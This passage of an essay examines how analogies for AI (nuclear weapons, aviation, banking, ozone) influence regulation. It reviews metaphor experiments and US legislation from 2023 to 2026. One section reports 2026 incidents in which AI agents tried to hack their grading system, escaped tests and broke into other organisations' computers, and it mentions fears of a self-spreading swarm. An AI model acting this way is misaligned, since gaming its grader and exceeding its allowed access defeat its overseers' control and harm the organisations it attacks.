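4. The design of policy. Calling AI a product suggests product-safety law, which can miss dangers that arise while a developer is still building the system.
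5. Laws and court rulings. In the mid-2000s American courts dealt with censorship claims against search engines by comparing search results to newspaper editorials.

These examples make it plausible that metaphors matter, but they can't show how much. Soviet hostility to cybernetics was part of a wider campaign against American ideas, which also damaged genetics and linguistics, so cybernetics might have suffered whatever metaphor its supporters chose.

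Maas warns against using analogies without examining them. A single comparison hides alternatives and may leave out an important feature of the technology or suggest one the technology lacks. The damage lasts longer once a term is in a statute. In the 1990s, for example, American export controls set thresholds for "high-performance computers" as if computers would not keep improving. (California's yearly review of its definition of a frontier model is one protection against this.) Maas recommends asking which features a metaphor hides and which other metaphors would fit the same facts.

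He does not rank the analogies, because he thinks a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for a label such as "black box", but someone who says that AI is like aviation and should therefore have a similar regulator is drawing a conclusion, which can be wrong.

### Metaphors in policy documents and the news

Researchers can count metaphors in texts to find out which ones dominate, but they usually invent their own categories for each set of texts, so one team's totals can't be compared with another's. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) proposes a standard list of 49 types. He grouped 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a database of common metaphors on all subjects, then checked his groups against 82 earlier studies of political language. His list could make future counts comparable, but it includes no counts for AI.

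*Metaphors for AI*, an overview of research mostly from 2025 on the blog Making Science Public, describes studies of particular texts. Researchers found bland metaphors of journeys, war and tools in the European Union's AI Act. Others found that UNESCO's guidance on using generative AI in schools and universities often described AI as if it were a person, such as a coach or a partner. Researchers also keep finding that the news media compare AI to humans, animals and forces of nature, and its development to a war, a race or a dance.

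Dramatic comparisons may be rarer in the AI Act because it is a statute. Lawyers draft statutes to be precise, and politicians who compare AI to the atomic bomb in a speech would not mention the bomb in a legal definition. A count of metaphors in the Act is therefore weak evidence of which comparisons its writers had in mind.

The overview found no academic study of the metaphors used in debates on AI safety, such as "guardrails" and "alignment". Hatz's review comes closest, but it covers only works that use the nuclear comparison, so it cannot show how common that comparison is.

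### What Americans compare AI to

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues recruited about 1,000 Americans online in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 and asked them for the best metaphor for how AI works. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like…" and gave a reason. The researchers removed answers that a chatbot had probably written, then used a clustering program and their own judgment to sort the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 main groups.

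People most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called it a thief, usually of artists' work or of jobs.

To measure how human each metaphor made AI seem, the researchers used a language model that predicts missing words. They hid the word "AI" in a sentence such as "AI is a teacher" and compared the probability that the model would fill the gap with "he" or "she" to the probability that it would choose "it":

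A = log [P(he or she) ÷ P(it)]

The share of metaphors that made AI sound like a person (those with a score above zero) rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons to a friend, a teacher, an assistant or a god became more common, and comparisons to a computer or a search engine became rarer. By a similar automated measure, the metaphors became 41% warmer, while the competence they implied fell by 8%.

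People's metaphors also helped to predict how much they trusted AI. Age, sex, race, date and how often someone used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor, along with its warmth, competence and human-likeness, raised this to 21%. But the metaphors may not have caused the trust, since someone who already likes a chatbot is more likely to call it a friend.

None of the 20 groups covers nuclear weapons, aircraft, medicines or electricity. Cheng and colleagues asked people how AI works and did not ask about regulation, so the public may still use these comparisons when thinking about regulation. Someone who answered "a very smart calculator" might have named aviation if asked how governments should regulate AI. The survey also ended before AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers in 2026.

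### Cues to the Second World War and Vietnam

Khong inferred from documents and interviews that historical analogies had influenced American leaders. An experiment can test for such influence more directly, because the researcher randomly assigns the analogies. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich reported such an experiment in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He described to students an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democracy, and asked them what the United States should do.

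Some students read a version with details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in railway boxcars and American officials holding a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other version, the refugees fled in small boats, as many had from Vietnam, and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state who had defended the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version recommended a more forceful response, even though neither the name of a building nor the refugees' means of transport affects whether a military intervention would succeed.

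The two groups did not differ in how similar they thought the crisis was to either war. The details apparently influenced their advice without making them consciously adopt an analogy. An official who sincerely denies being swayed by a historical comparison could therefore be wrong.

Gilovich's result is a reason to be suspicious of names such as "Manhattan Project 2", which the American energy secretary used for the competition over AI. Like Churchill Hall, the name reminds people of a war that America won, but it is not evidence that AI resembles that war. However, Gilovich's students weren't responsible for the outcome and had no one arguing with them, and nobody knows whether the effect would occur in a real debate about AI.

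### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" its neighbourhoods. The other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. The crime statistics were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

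Among students who read a description of crime as a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read a description of crime as a virus. The rest mostly proposed social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

Four more experiments, with participants recruited online, explored how the metaphor worked.

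| What the researchers changed | Beast | Virus | Was there an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the metaphor only once, in the first sentence | 71% | 54% | Yes |
| Removed it, but had people think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading | 64% | 65% | No |
| Asked which of four subjects people would investigate further | 40% | 22% | Yes |
| Asked the same, but moved the metaphor to the last sentence | 31% | 36% | No |

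(The percentages are for answers that favoured enforcement, or for people who chose to investigate policing or prisons.)

The synonym test rules out the simplest explanation, that the word "beast" merely reminds people of hunting and cages. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude from the last test that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. A phrase such as "the city's defense systems have weakened" suggests a different problem after the word "virus" than after "beast". If AI analogies work the same way, a witness who opens with a comparison to nuclear weapons will have more influence than one who ends with it.

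The metaphor shifted answers by about 18 percentage points or more in the two successful online experiments, whereas Republicans differed from other participants by only 8 or 9 points. Party therefore made little difference to what people recommended for an imaginary city, but this doesn't show that a metaphor could overcome party loyalty on a real bill. Republicans were also less likely than others to give the answer that matched their metaphor. Enforcement was the more popular answer even among the students who read about a virus, so the metaphor changed the size of the majority without reversing it.

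### The attempt to repeat the result

In later experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found that the metaphor still had an effect when people chose from a list of policies instead of proposing their own. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated this version with several improvements. They added a group who read that crime was simply a "problem", and tested a version of the report without other phrases that might reinforce the metaphor. In two of their four experiments, they also asked people for their views before giving them anything to read.

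Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments. The first, in the Netherlands, had 253 participants, and two in the United States had 259 and 252. Those samples were large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one, so they ran a fourth experiment with 1,026 people. In that experiment, 53% of those who read about a beast made an enforcement policy their first choice, compared with 55% of those who read about a virus and 56% of those who read about a problem.

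Reading the report changed people's minds, whichever version they read. Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0, if both of their top two policies were reforms, to 2, if both were enforcement. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American experiment. The alarming account of crime apparently made people want more policing, and the metaphor had no further effect. By the same reasoning, a vivid report of an AI agent attacking a company might increase support for regulation whether or not it compared AI to a nuclear weapon.

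The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They attributed the conflicting results to one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes combined with community outreach, which both teams had counted as enforcement. Earlier, 35 people had given this policy an average rating of 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). In 2014, a new sample of 242 people gave it an average of 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, they found the effect of the metaphor both in a new experiment of their own and in the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment.

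Changing how to count an answer after seeing the results is risky, since researchers can usually find some choice that produces the effect they expect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had evidence for their change, and they had remarked in 2013 that the policy was less clearly about enforcement than the others. They also ran another experiment, in which 521 participants chose between only more police patrols and better education, and found the effect again. This result does not depend on the disputed policy, but it comes from the team that made the original claim, and legislators seldom have just two options.

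Thibodeau and Boroditsky also questioned whether "problem" is a neutral substitute for "beast" or "virus". The word is less vivid, so a difference between the groups could come from the strength of the language rather than the metaphor. The same difficulty would affect experiments on AI, because telling people that AI is like nuclear weapons frightens them as well as giving them a comparison.

The effect is probably real in some conditions, but it is fragile. In the 2013 experiments with five policies, its size was 0.17 and 0.15 in Cohen's *w*, a measure on which 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. When opinion is evenly divided, 0.15 means a gap of about 15 percentage points between the groups. That would be large in an election, but it can disappear when researchers classify a single policy differently. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined the results of earlier experiments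 and also found a modest effect, with metaphors only slightly more persuasive than literal language and an average correlation of 0.07.

### The missing experiment on AI

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares AI to nuclear weapons for some people and to electricity or aircraft for others, then measures their support for regulation. The closest experiments vary the tone. In Germany, 862 people read a news-style article about AI, and those whose article stressed progress trusted AI more than those whose article stressed risk. Wording that made AI sound like a machine also increased trust. Among another 868 people, who talked to a chatbot, stressing progress increased trust only indirectly, by reducing fear. People who trust AI may still want it regulated, just as most people trust airliners but would be alarmed if governments stopped inspecting them.

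An experiment to test whether comparisons change opinions would not be hard to run. All participants would read the same description of a specific rule, such as mandatory testing with power to block a model's release. Three groups would also read a comparison of AI with aircraft, nuclear weapons or electricity, respectively, and a fourth would read no comparison. Because the nuclear comparison is frightening, another group would need to read an equally frightening passage about AI without an analogy. If both passages raised support for the rule by the same amount, the likely cause would be fear rather than the analogy.

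The experiment would need about 8,000 people, or nearly 1,600 in each of its five groups, to detect an analogy raising support for a rule from 50% to 55%. This assumes the usual standards of an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. By the same standards, detecting a gap as large as the one in the first crime experiment (74% versus 56%) takes only about 110 people per group.

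### From volunteers to legislators

In most of these experiments, each participant hears one comparison and nobody disputes it, but legislators hear several. In a single hearing, one witness may compare AI to aircraft and the next may compare it to electricity. In a 2004 study, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked Americans whether to allow a rally by an extremist group. People were more willing to allow it if they heard only about free speech, and less willing if they heard only about public safety. Those who heard both arguments tended to follow the values they already held. Rival analogies for AI may likewise leave supporters and opponents of regulation with roughly the views they started with.

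People can draw different lessons from the same analogy. An essay for the Rockefeller Foundation describes the Korean War as the example of a quagmire to avoid in Vietnam, whereas Khong found that the Korean analogy favoured gradual escalation. Similarly, some people take the nuclear analogy as a reason to have international inspectors, and others as a reason to win a race. If an experiment recorded only whether support for "regulation" rose or fell, these reactions could cancel out and go undetected.

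Legislators also have to consider advisers, party leaders and voters, and they may spend months on a bill, while an online volunteer spends five minutes on a questionnaire. A single word should therefore influence legislators less. But the way a choice is described can still affect experienced politicians. In 2018, Lior Sheffer and colleagues found that the willingness of elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel to take risks depended on whether a policy's results were presented as lives saved or lives lost.

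An analogy could also matter in politics without changing anyone's mind. A senator who already wants mandatory testing can use the comparison with aircraft to explain a vote to constituents, or to borrow the design of an existing agency. Surveys that count analogies would include this use, but a persuasion experiment would find no effect.

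## How analogies fared when laws were debated, 2023 to 2026

American politicians have debated rules for frontier AI models since 2023, long enough to check whether analogies shape legislation. If they do, new laws should come to resemble the institutions that people compare AI to. For example, someone who convinced Congress that a frontier model is like an airliner should eventually get something like the FAA. Most people who asked for a powerful regulator got a disclosure law or a voluntary agreement instead.

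### The printing press and the atom bomb

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) is the official record of a hearing on May 16, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The witnesses were Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened with a fake recording of his voice. He then said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

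In the transcript published by HackerNoon, Senator Josh Hawley asks whether AI will be an innovation like the printing press, which spread knowledge and led to greater liberty, or like the atom bomb. Altman preferred the printing press comparison, and CNN (2023) reported that he spoke of a "printing press moment" that still required safeguards. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That'll Totally Work* (2023), he also expected people to get used to AI-generated text as they had got used to altered photographs, though the change would be "like that, but on steroids".

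The comparisons to the printing press and the atomic bomb did not suggest any particular rule, and the witnesses turned to more ordinary institutions for their proposals. Altman suggested an American or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away", as Cheddar reported, and he cited the IAEA as a precedent for a global body. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the FDA's. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Hawley, who had raised the bomb comparison, worried that companies would capture a new agency and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Four months later he and Blumenthal published an outline for a law with a licensing body, but Congress did not enact it.

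President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was much milder. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, as PPC Land reports.

Two weeks after the hearing, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The statement compares AI with nuclear war only as a priority and proposes no rule, so people who would never have agreed on a law could sign it.

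The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the sentence in full, including its comparison with nuclear war, in a speech that October, but he chose not to legislate. He said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and he announced an institute to test models. RUSI, a British defence research institute, points out that this body evaluates companies' models only on a voluntary basis.

### California's two bills

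In February 2024, Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing a licence, but the state's attorney general could have sued them.

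Four supporters of SB 1047, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, wrote that dangerous AI systems faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. Their argument relies on the principle that more dangerous activities deserve more regulation, not on any similarity between AI and those businesses. That makes it hard to rebut, but it gives no reason to prefer SB 1047 to any other rule. Elon Musk made a similar point about products that put the public at risk.

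Ng, who opposed the bill, compared a model to an electric motor. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other members of Congress from California. Anthropic asked legislators to rely mainly on penalties after a catastrophe rather than enforcement beforehand. After legislators adopted some of Anthropic's changes, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

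The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection is close to Ng's conclusion, though Newsom did not use the motor analogy.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Like SB 1047, it sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies wherever a model is used. If Newsom's two objections had decided his 2024 veto, he should have vetoed this bill too. The main difference was the burden on developers. SB 53 is a disclosure law and does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks of the kind it requires, so the law required little of the largest developers that they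 had not already offered. Newsom also had the advice of the California report, which drew on the history of tobacco, but a legislator could have used that history just as well to support SB 1047.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul got them to agree to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They also created an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. That put AI under a banking supervisor nine months before Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but the office was not set up to place staff inside AI companies.

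Of the source cases, California's law most clearly shaped New York's. OpenAI took the same approach in June 2026, when it proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would adopt recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Legislators who copy an existing AI law can skip the argument about whether AI is like aircraft, but they also inherit the compromises that law's sponsors had to make.

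### The internet comparison in Congress

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier call for licensing. Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, described the change as a pivot to "opposing all meaningful regulation". Models had become much more capable since 2023, so if Altman had been responding only to their capabilities, he should have moved towards stricter rules. But the country also had a new president, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just alarmed Washington with a cheap and capable model.

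Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired that hearing, wanted to treat AI the way President Clinton and Congress had treated the early internet. He supported a measure to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. So the internet comparison, the most popular one against regulation, had not prevented state laws, and the comparisons with the IAEA and the FDA had not led to a licensing agency.

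Amodei called for a regulator like the FAA in June 2026, eight days after Trump's order created a voluntary review of frontier models. He had previously supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) found in September that the United States still had no mandatory national framework, though Congress was considering several bills.

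The government did take two frontier models off the market that June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls were designed for weapons and for civilian goods with military uses. Officials already had this power, so they did not have to persuade Congress that a model resembles a weapon. This is the best example in the record of a legal category affecting a frontier model, and speeches about nuclear weapons had little to do with it.

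### The incidents of summer 2026

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets and also tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei writes that they behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", although no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems, and that Meta also disclosed an incident. Scribner reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some development and resumed it after adding safeguards.

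Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July six writers, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed spreading the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic backed an appeal for governments to coordinate to slow risky jumps in capability.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in mid-September. Besides embedded evaluators, he called for companies in democracies to coordinate and for an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He made the change because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

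Amodei still thought that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time could not scheme or act coherently. Using a pause to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He now considers models a rich source of evidence about what can go wrong. The comparison explains why extra time would be more useful to safety researchers now. It is a weaker argument for having done nothing in 2023, because governments could have used the time to hire testers and write laws even if researchers had nothing to study.

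### Replies to the September essay

*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that Altman agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access. Sixteen months earlier, he had asked the Senate not to slow his company down.

Critics focused on Amodei's claim that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking. Julie Andersen Hill, a law dean and specialist in bank regulation, told CNBC that bank supervisors can stop a line of business, limit a bank's growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close the bank. She did not know what evaluators would be doing without such powers, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the CNBC story.

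Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, offered Arthur Andersen as a rival analogy. The accounting firm approved the misleading books of Enron, an energy company that paid it large fees and collapsed in 2001. Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators, and expected them to apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earned a fifth of what the engineers working beside them earned.

Both critics accepted that banking was relevant and used it to identify what Amodei's plan lacked. An analogy can thus work against the person who introduces it, because it gives opponents a standard to apply. Amodei had called on governments to require other companies to accept evaluators, which answers part of Karpf's complaint about voluntary monitoring. It does not answer Hill's, because a legal right to enter the building would not let evaluators give the company orders.

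### Calls for prohibition

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wanted governments to go further. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged them to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Calling the incidents warning shots implies that worse ones will follow. Kapoor and Narayanan found some support in the same incidents for their view that warnings will arrive before serious harm.

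Miotti had appeared earlier in *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), whose caption presented the ozone hole as an existential threat that the world stopped by coming together quickly. He also discussed tobacco regulation on the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. The ozone comparison is a good reply to the claim that countries never agree to give up a profitable product. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict ozone-depleting chemicals while scientists were still establishing how much damage they did.

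Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, industrial countries first agreed only to halve production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals over about a decade. They decided on a complete phase-out three years later, so the treaty is at least as good a precedent for gradual limits as for prohibition. Manufacturers could also sell substitutes, and most people who bought a refrigerator noticed no difference. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can offer narrower AI tools as a substitute, but companies that expect superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars are unlikely to consider them equivalent.

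Senator Sanders made a simpler argument that used no analogy. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he wrote that if the heads of AI companies admit they are losing control of their technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. Later in September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

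Under a separate public appeal, which Hardin (2026) announced for the Future of Life Institute, the prohibition would end once superintelligence was reliably safe and had public support. The closest familiar comparison is again drug approval, though this rule would apply to development as well as sale.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. It describes four layers of control:

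1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that laws might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord morally binding and compared it to "a constitution". Nobody can enforce the accord, whereas courts can enforce a constitution against a government that dislikes it. Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the document only "a start".

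The four layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts much more than they resemble aviation or nuclear control. Those companies have internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of independent directors. Congress put much of this system into law in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The accord therefore most closely matches the institution that Karpf had cited as a warning twelve days earlier, but it lacks the legal penalties that Congress added because of Enron. The resemblance does not prove that anyone drafting the accord reasoned from company accounts. Executives who already report to auditors and boards may simply have found the arrangement easy to accept.

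### Amodei's November outline

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without limit), and pacing. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

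The idea of a speed limit on AI development is also an analogy. Speed limits work on roads because police can measure a car's speed and faster cars do more damage when they crash. AI companies could measure how much of their research AI performs, or how quickly their models improve on tests, but legislators would have to choose a measure and show that it rises with the danger.

Amodei also rejected the comparison of building AI to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that developers and governments can change the odds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Amodei asserts more than he shows. Amodei must assume that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. The aviation analogy rests on the same assumption, which people who want a ban dispute.

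Some of the hardest bargaining was over matters for which nobody had a popular analogy. One was whether a federal law should override state laws. The framework that Anthropic published with Amodei's June essay would have let states regulate matters outside the safety functions that the federal law covered. In October a draft bill leaked from the company. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than nothing. By November Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas. He also wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they had complied with the law.

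### Whether the comparisons made the difference

| Comparison | What its users wanted | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear agency, drug regulator (2023) | Licensing or review before release | Required reports on safety tests until January 2025 |
| Sandwich shops (2024) | SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it |
| The early internet (2025) | Light federal rules and no state ones | The Senate refused to block state laws |
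| Tobacco and social media (2025) | Disclosure | California and New York passed disclosure laws |
| Aircraft (June 2026) | Mandatory tests and power to block release | Washington kept its review voluntary |
| Bank supervisors (September 2026) | Compulsory access for evaluators | The White House agreed a voluntary accord |
| Ozone hole (2025–26) | An international ban | No ban passed |

People who want strict rules usually compare AI to something frightening or heavily regulated, and strict rules are harder to pass whatever the comparison. The table is therefore not good evidence that tobacco is a more persuasive comparison than aircraft. California's two bills are a fairer test because the author, governor and computing-power threshold were the same. The demanding bill failed and the mild one passed, which suggests that the burden on developers mattered more than the comparisons.

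Industry lobbying is one explanation for this. Companies opposed SB 1047, and the final RAISE Act was weaker than the version legislators had passed. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. But officials might also have preferred mild rules because they did not yet know what to test for, which was Amodei's reason for supporting only disclosure at the time.

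A common argument against federal rules is that the United States would fall behind China if it slowed down alone, a fear Scribner describes. Even supporters of regulation share some of this fear, and The Decoder called Amodei's June plan for an alliance of democracies "Cold War logic in AI clothing". But competition with China cannot be the whole explanation, because California and New York also stopped at disclosure, and they do not conduct foreign policy.

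The European Union went further with its AI Act, which has been in force since 2024 and builds on the product-safety law that already covers goods such as toys and machinery. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can restrict or recall a model. Europe had product-safety law to extend and few leading AI companies to object. Even so, France and Germany pressed for lighter duties on general-purpose models in late 2023, when both had start-ups that hoped to compete. The European case fits the view that economic interests matter, but it also suggests that an analogy has more effect when lawmakers can act on it by extending an existing kind of law.

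Incidents had a more visible effect than analogies did. Under the accord, companies are supposed to stop their models from hacking other systems, which models had just done, and Altman went from resisting delay to supporting it. But the incidents did not determine the response. Sanders concluded from them that a ban was needed, Amodei concluded that a slower pace was needed, and Trump agreed to self-policing. The incidents probably explain why politicians returned to the subject in September 2026 better than what each politician proposed.

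### What speeches leave out

Public statements are poor evidence of motives. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union for lighter treatment of its general-purpose systems. Altman may have sincerely wanted one kind of rule and opposed another, but the hearing did not reveal the lobbying.

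Amodei's changes are just as hard to interpret. He moved from disclosure to aviation in June and added bank supervisors in September, as models became more dangerous, which is what someone following the evidence would do. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Karpf points out, was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. The essays are consistent with both Karpf's account and the one in which Amodei was following the evidence.

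Speeches also don't show influence that happens earlier. A comparison with the FAA might lead a legislative aide to draft a testing bill that never reaches a vote, or persuade a company to accept disclosure as the lesser evil. Neither effect would show up in a list of enacted laws. Khong could study the decision to fight in Vietnam through declassified papers from the time. For AI, the equivalent records are drafts, staff memos and lobbying letters, most of which are still private.
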